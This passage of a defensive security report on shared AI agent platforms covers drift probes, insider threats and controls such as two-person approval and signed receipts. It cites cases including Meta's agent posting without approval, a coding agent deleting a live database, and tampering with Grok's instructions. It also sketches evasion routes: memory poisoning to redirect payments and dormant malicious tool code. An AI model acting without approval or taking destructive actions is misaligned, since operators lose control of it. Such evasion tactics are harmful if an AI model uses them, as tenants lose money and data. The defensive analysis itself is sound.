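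Suppose 95% of an agent's tool calls are correct and the operator wants to detect a fall to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Statisticians call these a 5% significance level (two-sided, because the test looks for a change in either direction) and 80% power. If $p_1$ is the old success rate, $p_2$ the new one and $\bar p$ their average, the number of trials needed before and again after the change is

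$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.90$, the test needs about 435 trials before the model change and 435 after. That is about 1.5% of the platform's daily tool calls, so the operator could run the test every day.

Smaller changes take far more trials.

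| Change in correct tool calls | Example | Trials before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 79.8% | Anthropic's worst hour, if every misrouted request failed | 74 |
| 95% to 90% | The fall in the text | 435 |
| 99.9% to 99.7% | The earlier example of drift, with 60 extra errors a day | About 7,800 |
| 95% to 94.2% | Anthropic's first weeks, if every misrouted request failed | About 13,800 |

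A set of 435 probes would therefore have had little chance of detecting the misrouting in its first weeks but would probably have caught it at its peak. Many misrouted requests must have produced usable answers, so detection was harder than the table indicates.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so repeating one prompt 435 times precisely measures the model's behavior on that prompt but reveals little about its behavior on others. A daily test at the 5% level will produce about 18 false alarms a year if the model does not change. Running a fresh set of trials after each alarm will rule out most of them. Without this check, staff will probably start ignoring real alarms.

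### Why an average can hide a dangerous change

Suppose 1,000 probes include 10 invoices on which the supplier's bank details have changed. The old model sends all 10 to a person for checking and gets 950 probes right overall. The new model sends only 5 of the 10 but gets 960 probes right overall. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but the new model would pay half of the invoices most likely to be fraudulent.

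An average can also hide how many answers have changed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong, with any beyond 4.2% offset by questions that went from wrong to right. A tenant whose agent relied on the newly wrong answers would not benefit from improvements on other questions.

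The operator should report dangerous cases separately and set a stricter rule for them. One wrong payment in ten might be enough to reject a new model, but the operator shouldn't trust a model just because it got all ten right, since that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

Some changes show up too rarely for a reasonable number of probes to detect. If a new model takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 calls, 435 probes have only a 35% chance of triggering it at least once. The live platform would have about 30 such actions a day. The operator can add more probes for the most dangerous actions, but it also needs permissions and approval rules that work when the probes have missed something.

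### Pinning, staged rollout and rollback

The operator should pin the model version and record it together with the provider's service, settings, standing instructions and tool schemas. If the operator changes the model and the instructions on the same day, it won't know which change caused a new fault.

Pinning a model version only postpones an upgrade. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its fixed versions available for only a few months. The GPT-5 version dated August 2025 was due to last 16 months. The operator should put the retirement date in its calendar and finish testing the replacement while the old version still works, because a retired model can't be used for comparison or rollback.

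After a new version passes the probes, the operator can give it to 30 of the 600 agents, chosen at random from those that only read data. These 30 agents will make 1,500 tool calls a day, at 50 calls each. If the results look normal, the operator can add more agents, ending with those that move money or change permissions. Each group needs its own probes, since a model that reads contracts well may still handle payments badly.

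During a staged rollout, an operator can detect only the changes it measures. OpenAI first tested its sycophantic update on a small group of users, whose approval helped persuade the company to launch it. An agent platform can usefully collect user ratings alongside tool-call records, but ratings alone are a poor substitute.

Before the rollout begins, the operator should decide which results will trigger a rollback and who can order one outside working hours. Returning to the old model doesn't undo a payment or restore a deleted file. Agents may also have saved wrong conclusions in memory under the new model, and the old model will process those notes the same way as its own. The operator therefore needs to mark every stored note and action with the model version that produced it, so staff can find the affected ones.

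A reviewer can test the whole procedure by having a staff member switch the model behind a test workspace without telling the people who run the probes. They should notice the change, identify the affected agents and restore the old version. If they don't notice until they are told, the platform would probably miss a real change too.

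## Platform operators and their staff

A staff member who can switch the model behind a test workspace can probably switch a live one too. On the invented platform, 12 people have production access to all 40 tenants, and their employer can tell them how to use it. An analyst should split the "operator staff" row of the actor table into five cases, because a control that stops one may not stop another.

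| Case | Can read | Can alter | Can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest employee with production access | Every tenant's prompts, memory, stored credentials and logs | Standing instructions, memory and model routing | Their own actions, if they can edit the logs |
| Outsider who steals an employee's account or bribes the employee | Whatever that employee can read, which for support staff may be only conversations and account details | Whatever that employee can alter | Often nothing, but the activity looks like normal work |
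| Company acting in its own interest | Everything it stores, including patterns across tenants | Everything, with proper approval | Anything its contracts don't require it to disclose |
| Company under a legal order | Any stored data the order covers | How long it keeps data, and who receives it | The order itself, if the law forbids disclosure |
| Operator error | Whatever the mistake exposes, often to people who weren't looking for it | Whatever the mistake deletes or misdirects | Nothing on purpose, though poor logs can hide the extent |

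Alterations by platform staff can be harder to find than theft. An engineer could add a note to a payment agent's memory saying that a supplier has changed banks. The agent would treat the note as something it learned earlier and send the next payment to the engineer's account. If the tenant compared the agent's instructions with the approved version, they would match. An engineer could also route one tenant's model calls through a server that keeps copies, without changing the agents' answers.

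### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

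xAI already had a review process for changes to Grok's instructions. The company said that the person had got around it, but did not reveal who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports. It was also the second such change in about three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval.

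Someone could alter an agent platform in a similar way, because one edit to the operator's standing instructions could affect all 600 agents. But Grok answered in public, where users could see that something was wrong. If an employee told purchasing agents to prefer one supplier, each tenant would see only a few plausible recommendations. The Grok case involved no reported data theft, and the account of it comes from xAI itself.

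A deliberate change by the company can do just as much damage. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts after another change to its instructions, and xAI removed the directive involved. Review might not have prevented this, because the reviewers could have agreed with the change.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Coinbase (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange, told US regulators that criminals had paid several contractors or employees in overseas support roles to copy customer records. The staff had access to those records for their jobs, and they took names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported that the theft affected tens of thousands of customers and called it the biggest security incident in the company's history.

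The staff could not access customers' passwords or private keys, or move their money, but the records still helped the criminals pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send funds. According to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, the criminals demanded $20 million, and the company refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to an arrest and conviction. Coinbase estimated its costs from the breach at $180 million to $400 million. In December 2025, its chief executive said that a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

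In the months before criminals emailed Coinbase their demand on 11 May, the company's monitoring had caught staff opening records without a business need, and the company had fired them. It concluded that these incidents belonged to one campaign only after the email arrived. An operator that catches one employee should therefore check whether other employees have done the same before it closes the case.

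BeyondMachines' *Coinbase Confirms Insider Data Breach Affecting Customer Support Systems* describes another case, in which a contractor looked at customer profiles without permission and a criminal group posted screenshots of a support panel. It isn't clear whether anyone bribed the contractor.

Coinbase doesn't run an agent platform, but its support staff had the same kind of access that an agent platform's support staff may need. The theft of Drift's tokens involved technology closer to an agent platform's, but Salesloft did not blame an employee.

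None of these cases is a confirmed theft of tenants' data by an agent platform's employee. That is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because the operator would hold most of the proof and have little reason to publish it.

### When a court overrides a deletion promise

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep its chat logs, including those it would normally delete, so the newspaper could investigate. OpenAI appealed, calling the order an overreach that put users' privacy at risk (Engadget, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

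OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered consumer ChatGPT and API content. An agent platform could therefore have promised tenants that it deleted their prompts after 30 days while its model provider was still keeping them. The order didn't cover customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store what they send through the API. Willison thought that other paying API users might move to providers whose retention policies no court had overridden.

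OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. But under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

OpenAI then had to hand over some logs. The news organisations first asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. A magistrate judge rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

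Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the reduced sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order on the evidence were enough to protect them. Removing personal details may protect a company less well than a person, because a contract's price and product description can identify the company without its name.

In July 2026, the news organisations in the same lawsuit asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, adds that an OpenAI engineer allegedly testified about a database of around 78 million anonymised conversations, which OpenAI had allegedly used internally to measure possible copyright infringement.

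OpenAI opposed the request for sanctions and denied that it had broken the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the court had not yet ruled on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The preservation order covered API content, so an agent platform could face a similar one. The allegation about the database is unproven and concerns ChatGPT conversations. It still gives tenants a reason to ask about anonymised copies, which an operator might not count as customer data and may keep after deleting the originals.

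### Operator mistakes

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without the colleague's approval. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an employee followed the agent's inaccurate advice and gave engineers access to company and user data they weren't approved to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to Futurism, and more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

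Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. It also pointed out that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer could have checked the answer. The case is only moderately comparable to one on an agent platform, because the agent was an internal assistant. But an operator's engineers may also take advice from agents, and a wrong permission on a shared platform could expose 40 companies' data.

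Operators can also make mistakes in designing their services. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how a coding agent working for PocketOS, a car rental software firm, deleted the firm's live database through Railway, its infrastructure provider. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. The deletion also removed the backups, which were on the same storage volume. Railway later recovered the data and gave API users the same 48 hours. Its service isn't an agent platform, but an agent platform could easily let people undo deletions that agents can't.

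The closest case in this group is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to the internet. The database held about 1.5 million authentication tokens for agents, along with email addresses and private messages. Outsiders could both read and change its contents. Moltbook didn't run its users' agents, but it stored credentials for all of them in one place, as many agent platforms do.

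### Why tenants see so little

Tenants can investigate their own employees, but they depend on the operator for evidence about the operator. Bollinger and colleagues report that when a vendor supplies agents as part of a commercial product, customers get a filtered view of their own activity through the vendor's reports. They can't see the vendor's detailed records of model calls or any patterns across customers, and the vendor doesn't have to disclose those patterns. This description comes from published research and a few expert interviews, so some vendors may show customers more.

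Suppose one of the 12 staff reads five conversations from each of the 40 tenants in a month. A tenant with a perfect list of who opened its data would see five entries that looked like ordinary support work. The operator could see that one person had opened 200 conversations and check whether support requests explained all of them.

Protecting tenants from one another can also give the operator more control. Arceo and Narsing recommend running the agent loop on the operator's servers. This is a sensible defense against a hostile tenant, but it means the operator both runs the checks and keeps the evidence.

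Some model providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. This leaves less for staff to read or a court to demand, but if a payment goes wrong, the tenant also has less evidence of why.

### The case for some staff access

Operators have good reasons to let staff see some customer data. If the accounts clerk's agent keeps rejecting valid invoices, a support engineer may need to read the conversation to find the fault. Anthropic reported that its 2025 server faults were harder to identify and reproduce because its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

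Someone also has to look for abuse. A tenant that uses its agents to attack outsiders won't report itself or approve an investigation, so the operator can't let every tenant veto one.

Neither reason requires 12 people to have permanent access to everything. If the platform handles 30,000 tool calls a day and an automated filter flags one in every 1,000, staff have 30 calls a day to review. The operator can give one reviewer access to the conversations containing those calls for an hour and keep the rest closed.

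For ordinary support, the tenant can approve access to a particular conversation for a limited time. For abuse investigations and emergencies, a second employee can approve it, and the operator can tell the tenant afterwards unless that would harm the investigation or break the law. The operator should record both kinds of access in a log that none of the 12 can edit.

### Approval by two people

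Tenants need two-person approval for risky edits to their agents. The operator should need it too, for changes to standing instructions, model routing, permissions and log settings, and for bulk access to tenants' data. This also makes a stolen account less useful, because the thief needs a second account to approve the action.

xAI's experience shows why the software that installs a change has to refuse it without a valid approval. Publishing the instructions, as xAI began to do on GitHub, lets outsiders review them, but doesn't prove that the published version is the one in use.

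The operator should also choose the approver at random. Suppose 2 of the 12 staff have taken bribes. If they can choose their own approvers, they will choose each other. If the system picks one of the other 11 at random, a dishonest request has a 1 in 11 chance of reaching the accomplice. Ten attempts would still give the two about a 61% chance of success, so the operator needs to investigate refused requests.

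During an outage at night, one engineer may have to act without a second person's approval. This emergency access should be rare, because an operator that uses it every week doesn't really have two-person approval. It should also expire quickly, alert someone outside the engineer's team and require a review the next day.

Two-person approval does little to stop decisions by the company itself. If managers or a court instruct staff to copy a tenant's data, both employees will probably approve.

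### Keys held by the customer

A tenant can encrypt its stored data with a key kept in its own key service. The platform then has to send that service a request whenever it decrypts the data, so the tenant gets a record of each request and can refuse further ones. Someone who steals a copy of the database gets only encrypted text. An exposure like Moltbook's would do much less harm if the stored messages and tokens were encrypted this way.

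However, the model needs readable text, so the platform has to decrypt an invoice before putting it in the model's context. An employee who controls the runtime can copy the invoice then. The model provider also receives the readable text. The key service's record shows that the platform decrypted the invoice, but may not show whether the clerk's agent or an engineer caused the request.

Customer-held keys give some protection against legal orders for old data, because the operator can't decrypt it after the tenant withdraws the key. But a court could order the operator to keep readable copies of new data as it passes through, much as OpenAI had to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted.

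A tenant can test the arrangement by storing a unique phrase in a test workspace, withdrawing the key and then searching for the phrase. The operator should also search its logs, caches, search index and backups. If either finds a readable copy, the key didn't protect that copy.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

A tenant could check the operator's logs if the service that receives each tool call kept a separate record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello in which that service signs a receipt for the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. On a shared platform, the owner would be the tenant.

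The agent's authorisation token contains the tenant's public encryption key. When the clerk's agent schedules a payment, the payment service checks the token's signature and carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a short record with the time, the type of action, the result, and fingerprints (hashes) of the input and output. It encrypts this record with the tenant's key and signs the result with its own:

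$$\text{receipt} = \text{Sign}_{\text{service}}\big(\text{Encrypt}_{\text{tenant}}(\text{record})\big)$$

The service sends the receipt to a transparency log, which only allows new entries. Independent witnesses sign the log's state, so the log's operator can't rewrite old entries without being noticed. The tenant finds its receipts by hashing the agent's token and searching the log for that hash. It then checks that each receipt is in the log, verifies the service's signature and decrypts the record.

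An employee of the platform could delete the payment from the platform's logs but couldn't remove the receipt. They also couldn't forge another receipt, because the platform doesn't have the payment service's signing key. Someone who steals that key can put a false date in a receipt but can't change when the receipt log accepted it, so Sello uses the log's time to decide whether the service had already cancelled the key.

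The protocol assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest and uncompromised during the period in question. If every service colludes with the operator, together they can invent a consistent false history. When the agent calls several independent services, a false payment record may lack matching receipts from the contract system or the bank.

One honest service won't expose every lie, though. A contract system can confirm that the agent read the contract, but it has no record of a payment it didn't handle. Tools that the operator runs aren't independent, so the tenant should first find out who controls each signing key.

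The tenant's own identity provider should also issue the tokens. If the operator issued them, it could put its own encryption key in a token, or use one the tenant has never seen. The tenant wouldn't know what to search for and would never find the receipts.

Sello has other gaps. An employee who reads a conversation inside the platform calls no outside service, so nobody signs a receipt. An agent that calls no services leaves an empty trail, just like an agent that did nothing. A log could return 10 genuine receipts when 20 exist, and every check on those 10 would pass. To catch such omissions, Figuera suggests sending receipts to several independent logs or searching a complete copy of the log. The public entries also reveal which service signed each receipt, so a competitor might learn how often some agent uses a payroll service.

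Receipts add little processing time. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one in a batch took about 0.32. At 30,000 tool calls a day, all the services together would spend less than 14 seconds a day creating receipts, and all the tenants together would spend less than 10 seconds checking them. Figuera ran the tests on a laptop with a simulated log, so the figures leave out network delays.

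Adoption is a much bigger obstacle. Figuera reports that no service had adopted Sello in 2026 and that services have little incentive to. Until they do, a tenant can get part of the benefit by collecting records directly from its bank, email provider and other services, and comparing them with the operator's logs. A payment that appears in the bank's records but not in the operator's logs needs an explanation.

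### Confidential computing and its hardware attacks

Confidential computing aims to stop the operator from reading data in use. The processor runs a program in a protected area and encrypts its memory, so an administrator of the same machine can't simply read it. The tenant uses remote attestation to check what is running in the protected area before sending any secrets.

The tenant sends the protected area a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and a fingerprint of the loaded software. The number shows that the report is new. The tenant checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts. If both checks pass, the tenant's key service releases the decryption key to the protected area.

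Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that sends every prompt to the operator's log can still pass. An independent reviewer therefore has to check the source code and confirm that it produces the expected fingerprint, and repeat this for every update. The protection ends when the program sends text to an ordinary tool or model, so if the tenant wants to hide its prompts from the model's provider, the model has to run on protected hardware too.

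Recent attacks have also weakened the hardware's guarantee. Battering RAM and WireTap, both published in October 2025, used cheap devices attached to a server's memory to defeat protections from Intel and, in Battering RAM's case, AMD. TEE.fail, released later that month, worked on newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost under $1,000. It extracted signing keys used for attestation, so an unprotected machine could appear protected. This also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI processors.

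These attacks require physical access to the server. If the operator rents machines from a cloud company, the operator's 12 staff probably can't reach them, but the cloud company's technicians can. If the operator owns its data centre, the staff the tenant wants to keep out may be able to enter it. Chip makers generally don't promise that their products will prevent this sort of physical attack.

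StackWarp, an attack that researchers published in January 2026, exploited a flaw in AMD processors to let someone who controlled the host machine interfere with a protected virtual machine. It didn't require physical access. AMD issued fixes, so a tenant should refuse attestation from a machine without them.

Confidential computing is still useful against an employee who has remote access but can't touch the hardware. It is weaker against an operator that owns the machines and writes the software, and it doesn't prevent mistakes in approved code. For most tenants, tight limits on staff access are worth having first because they also protect data in support tools, which confidential computing may not cover.

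### What a tenant should ask

A tenant should ask for evidence from its own workspace where possible. An auditor's report can show that a control existed and worked in the cases the auditor sampled, but it doesn't show that nobody read this tenant's data.

| Question | Evidence that would count | Answer that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read our prompts, memory and credentials today? | A dated export of roles and the number of people in each, including contractors and the cloud provider's accounts | "Only authorised staff have access" |
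| Who opened our data last month, and why? | A list of each access with a reason and a support request or case number | A total for the whole platform |
| Can one person change our agents' instructions or model routing? | A live attempt on a test workspace that the system blocks | A written approval policy |
| Who can delete or edit the logs? | A copy sent continuously to storage that the tenant controls | "The logs are secure" |
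| What do you keep after we delete something? | Retention periods for logs, backups, anonymised copies and the model provider's copies | A deletion button |
| What happens if a court demands our data? | A contract term that requires notice where the law allows it, and an account of what the operator could hand over | "We comply with the law" |
| What can't your own staff read? | An attestation report or key withdrawal that the tenant has tested | A diagram with a padlock on it |

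The operator may have to withhold employees' names or details of an active abuse investigation. It can give each employee a fixed code so the tenant can see when the same person keeps opening its data. An outside auditor can check for patterns across tenants without showing one tenant another's records.

The tenant can test some of the answers by creating a workspace with a harmless dummy conversation and asking support for help with it. When support staff open the conversation, the tenant's copy of the access log should show an entry with the right time and reason. The tenant should then ask the operator to have an engineer open the same conversation through the database instead of the support screen. If the log shows only the first access, it covers the support tool but not engineers who use the production database directly.

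## Ranking the actors and assigning the controls

An operator can't run every useful check at once, so it has to decide which actors to deal with first. One simple method is to multiply how often an event is likely to happen by how many tenants it would hit:

$$\text{expected tenants hit per year} = \text{events per year} \times \text{tenants hit per event}$$

The table below applies this to the invented platform. The chances and the numbers of tenants affected are also invented, because none of the studies of insiders, tool marketplaces or support staff gives a rate for shared agent platforms.

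| Event | Chance per year (invented) | Tenants hit each time (invented) | Expected tenants hit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant insider misuses an agent | 1–2% in each of the 40 tenants | 1 | 0.4–0.8 |
| An attacker takes over the publisher of a widely used tool | 2–5% for the whole platform | 25 | 0.5–1.25 |
| Someone misuses an operator account | 0.5–1% for the whole platform | 40 | 0.2–0.4 |

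Each percentage needs a label that shows what it covers. If the 2–5% applied to each of the 35 publishers rather than to the whole platform, the operator could expect 0.7 to 1.75 takeovers a year, 35 times as many.

The insider and publisher ranges overlap, so these figures aren't enough to rank them. Insiders come first if both chances are 2% (0.8 tenants against 0.5), but publishers come first if the insider chance is 1% and the publisher chance is 5% (1.25 against 0.4). The order changes when the publisher chance rises above 1.6 times the insider chance (40 ÷ 25). An operator that puts the insider chance at 1.5% only needs to know whether the publisher chance is above or below 2.4%. If it can't tell, it should record the order as a judgement and start with whichever risk is cheaper to reduce.

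Misuse of an operator account has the smallest expected figure but the worst single event. It would happen only once in 100 to 200 years on average, but it would hit all 40 customers at once. Insider cases are more frequent. With these inputs, the platform has a 33–55% chance of at least one in any year, so the operator can plan for them as a regular cost. A company that could survive losing one customer but not 40 should also set a limit on the largest event it will accept.

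Counting tenants gives every incident the same weight. A clerk who looks up a colleague's salary counts the same as an engineer who copies a company's entire document store. If misuse of an operator account did five times as much damage per tenant as an insider case (another invented figure), its 0.2–0.4 would be equivalent to 1–2 insider cases, above the whole insider range.

Wrong tool calls are a better measure of the loss from upstream model drift than the number of tenants it reaches. The served model is nearly certain to change at least once a year, and the change will reach all 40 tenants, so drift would score about 40 in this table even if it only altered the wording of a few emails. In the earlier example, a changed model made 60 extra wrong calls a day, or 1,680 if nobody noticed for four weeks. Finding the change a week sooner would avoid 420 of them. To compare drift with theft,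 the operator would have to estimate the cost of both, using records of what its own wrong calls have cost to fix.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies recommend rating agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility can separate events that otherwise score the same. For example, staff can restore a supplier's old address but can't undo the copying of a contract by a thief. In July, ASD (2026) also advised organisations to make sure they can review agents' actions, reverse them where necessary and stop an agent while it is working.

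The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on first. Suppose the operator gives each tool update to 5 tenants and waits a week before releasing it to the rest. If someone finds the malicious code in that week, the publisher event affects 5 tenants instead of 25, and the expected figure falls from 0.5–1.25 to 0.1–0.25. An attacker could get around this by programming the code to stay inactive for two weeks, so the operator shouldn't count on the full reduction.

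Limiting each operator account to 10 tenants would save less on average, because it only reduces 0.2–0.4 to 0.05–0.1. But the largest event on the list would then hit 25 tenants instead of 40, which may matter more to the company than a better average.

### How the ranking changes for one tenant

The accounts clerk's employer has only its own data to lose, so the number of other tenants hit hardly matters to it. If it uses the popular tool, its yearly chance of being hit is 2–5% through the publisher, 1–2% through an insider and 0.5–1% through an operator account. If it doesn't use the tool, insiders are the most likely route. The operator account is the least likely route in both cases, although an attack through it could hit the most tenants at once.

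The tenant should also replace the 1–2% with its own estimate. A company with 5,000 employees and many shared agents probably has a higher chance of insider misuse than one with 20 employees, so the platform's average is a poor estimate for either.

The operator and the tenant also face different losses. If an insider steals $100,000 from the clerk's employer, the operator may lose nothing, so it has little financial reason to build logs that link each payment to a person. A tenant that adopts the operator's ranking could therefore be well protected against a platform-wide disaster but have poor evidence about its own staff. The tenant should ask for those logs in the contract.

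### Counting an attack chain once

Avoiding the popular tool may not fully protect a tenant, because one attack can use several actors' access in turn. Suppose an attacker takes over the publisher and releases a malicious update. The updated tool copies a service account's credential from the server where it runs. If the operator uses that account for the whole platform, the attacker can read data from all 40 tenants, including the 15 that never installed the tool.

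Take a 4% yearly chance of the takeover, which is within the invented range, and suppose the attacker finds the shared credential half the time. The rest of the time, the attack reaches only the 25 tenants that use the tool. The expected number of tenants hit per year is

$$0.04 \times (0.5 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 40) = 1.3$$

A spreadsheet might have separate rows for publishers, stolen service accounts and failures of tenant separation. The publisher row would show 0.04 × 25 = 1.0, and the other two would each show 0.02 × 40 = 0.8. The total of 2.6 is twice the correct figure.

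The mistake also makes some controls look more effective than they are. Giving each tenant its own service account would limit the attack to the 25 tenants with the tool and reduce the expected figure by 0.3, from 1.3 to 1.0. In the spreadsheet, the same change would appear to remove two rows and reduce the figure by 1.6.

To avoid counting the attack three times, the analyst should put the whole chain in one row, under the actor whose access brings the attack onto the platform, here the publisher. The stolen credential and the failed separation become steps in that row, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Credential thefts that begin elsewhere, such as with an engineer, still need their own row, which should exclude thefts through a tool.

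Baek and colleagues' format suits such chains. They label each threat with the parts of the system it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates and the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels of each kind, so the publisher chain can be a single entry that crosses both the publisher and tenant boundaries. The labels don't record the order of events, so the analyst has to add it to show which control could stop the attack earliest.

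The reviewed studies mostly tested single agents, with less coverage of attacks that unfold over a long period or spread between agents. Estimates for the later steps of an attack chain will therefore often rest on less evidence than the estimate for the first step.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contains a similar hypothetical attack chain. A company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's permissions. An attacker takes over the component and can use account-management functions because the agent still relies on permission decisions made at start-up. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

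A permission review, a fresh check on every request and better separation between the agents could each have stopped this attack at a different step. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But if one administrator account can switch off all three, an attacker only needs to steal that account to get past them.

### Assigning controls to those who can carry them out

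The organisation responsible for a control should be able to change or block what that control protects. For example, a tenant can't repair the operator's database filter, and the operator can't judge whether a tenant's employee needs the payroll folder.

| Control | Who carries it out | What others have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who can edit and share agents, and review leavers' agents | Tenant | The operator supplies lists of roles, tokens and changes |
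| Keep tenants' data and code apart | Operator | Tenants or an outside tester look for dummy records across the boundary |
| Compare tool updates and remove bad tools | Operator | The publisher supplies source code and signed releases |
| Protect the release process and report break-ins | Publisher | The operator sets a deadline for notice in the contract |
| Keep model versions stable and announce changes | Model provider | The operator runs probes in case no notice comes |
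| Limit access by operator staff | Operator | Tenants or an outside auditor keep a copy of the access log |
| Cancel a stolen credential | Whoever issued it | Whoever lost it reports the theft at once |

Tenants usually have a contract with the operator but none with the publishers or the model provider. If a publisher reports a break-in, the operator therefore has to warn the tenants, and the tenants' contracts should set a deadline for doing so.

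Some controls need two organisations. The clerk's employer would bear the loss, so it should set the amount above which a payment needs a person's approval, and the operator should enforce that limit because it runs the software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval.

Gaps are most likely where the tenant and the operator could each reasonably think the other is responsible. If a tenant adds its own tool and the operator hosts it, each may expect the other to review the tool's updates. For each control, the assessment should name one person who has agreed to be responsible for it.

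### Where the published guidance differs

A Frontier Model Forum brief divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants whose sites agents visit, and users. Deployers have the most concrete duties, which include isolating agents, limiting their permissions, monitoring them and, where appropriate, keeping audit logs. The brief defines tool and harness providers, but its list of responsibilities includes no specific duties for them.

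This division is hard to apply to a shared platform. The operator provides the harness and also deploys agents, while a tenant that offers an agent to its own customers is arguably a deployer too. The brief doesn't specify which of them should limit that agent's permissions. The Forum's members are AI developers, so they have a stake in how much work falls to deployers and users.

The government guidance, which CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released on 1 May, addresses its design advice mainly to developers, its development advice to developers and vendors, and its deployment and operation advice to vendors and operators. "Operator" here means whoever runs the agents. On a shared platform that could be the tenant, the company running the platform, or both, so a contract that copies the guidance should define the word.

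Both documents also refer readers to general frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Forum considers NIST's Cybersecurity Framework still relevant to infrastructure, but says it was not designed for the capabilities of current agents. The agencies recommend aligning agent controls with NIST's zero-trust architecture, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the organisation's network. If applied strictly, this architecture would cover operator staff as well as agents.

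*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released it in December 2025. The list sorts risks by weakness, so it doesn't assign the work to anyone. An analyst can use it to check whether a row in the actor table has missed a technique. But the publisher chain fits under both supply-chain vulnerabilities and identity abuse, and also under cascading failures if it spreads between agents. A company that scores each entry separately could count the chain three times.

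*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, comes closer to the problem of divided control. It distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. For each risk, it identifies who is in a position to act. A shared platform most resembles the second kind, in which no customer controls the whole system. The comparison is imperfect because the report is about agents that interact, and different tenants' agents normally shouldn't.

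These sources differ most on insiders and operator staff.

| Source | How it divides the work | Who appears as an insider | Treatment of platform operator staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, third parties and users | Anyone with authorised access, including by accident; also agents | No separate role |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Developers, vendors and operators | An employee in one scenario; also compromised agents | No scenario in which they are hostile |
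| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Not by organisation | Rogue agents, in a later presentation | No separate entry |
| Reid and colleagues | By who can act in each kind of system | People who break agreed rules are out of scope | Out of scope if they break agreed rules |

The presentation *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats". NIST hosts the slides on its website, but they aren't NIST guidance. A company that used only this definition could list insiders in its assessment and still leave out every human employee.

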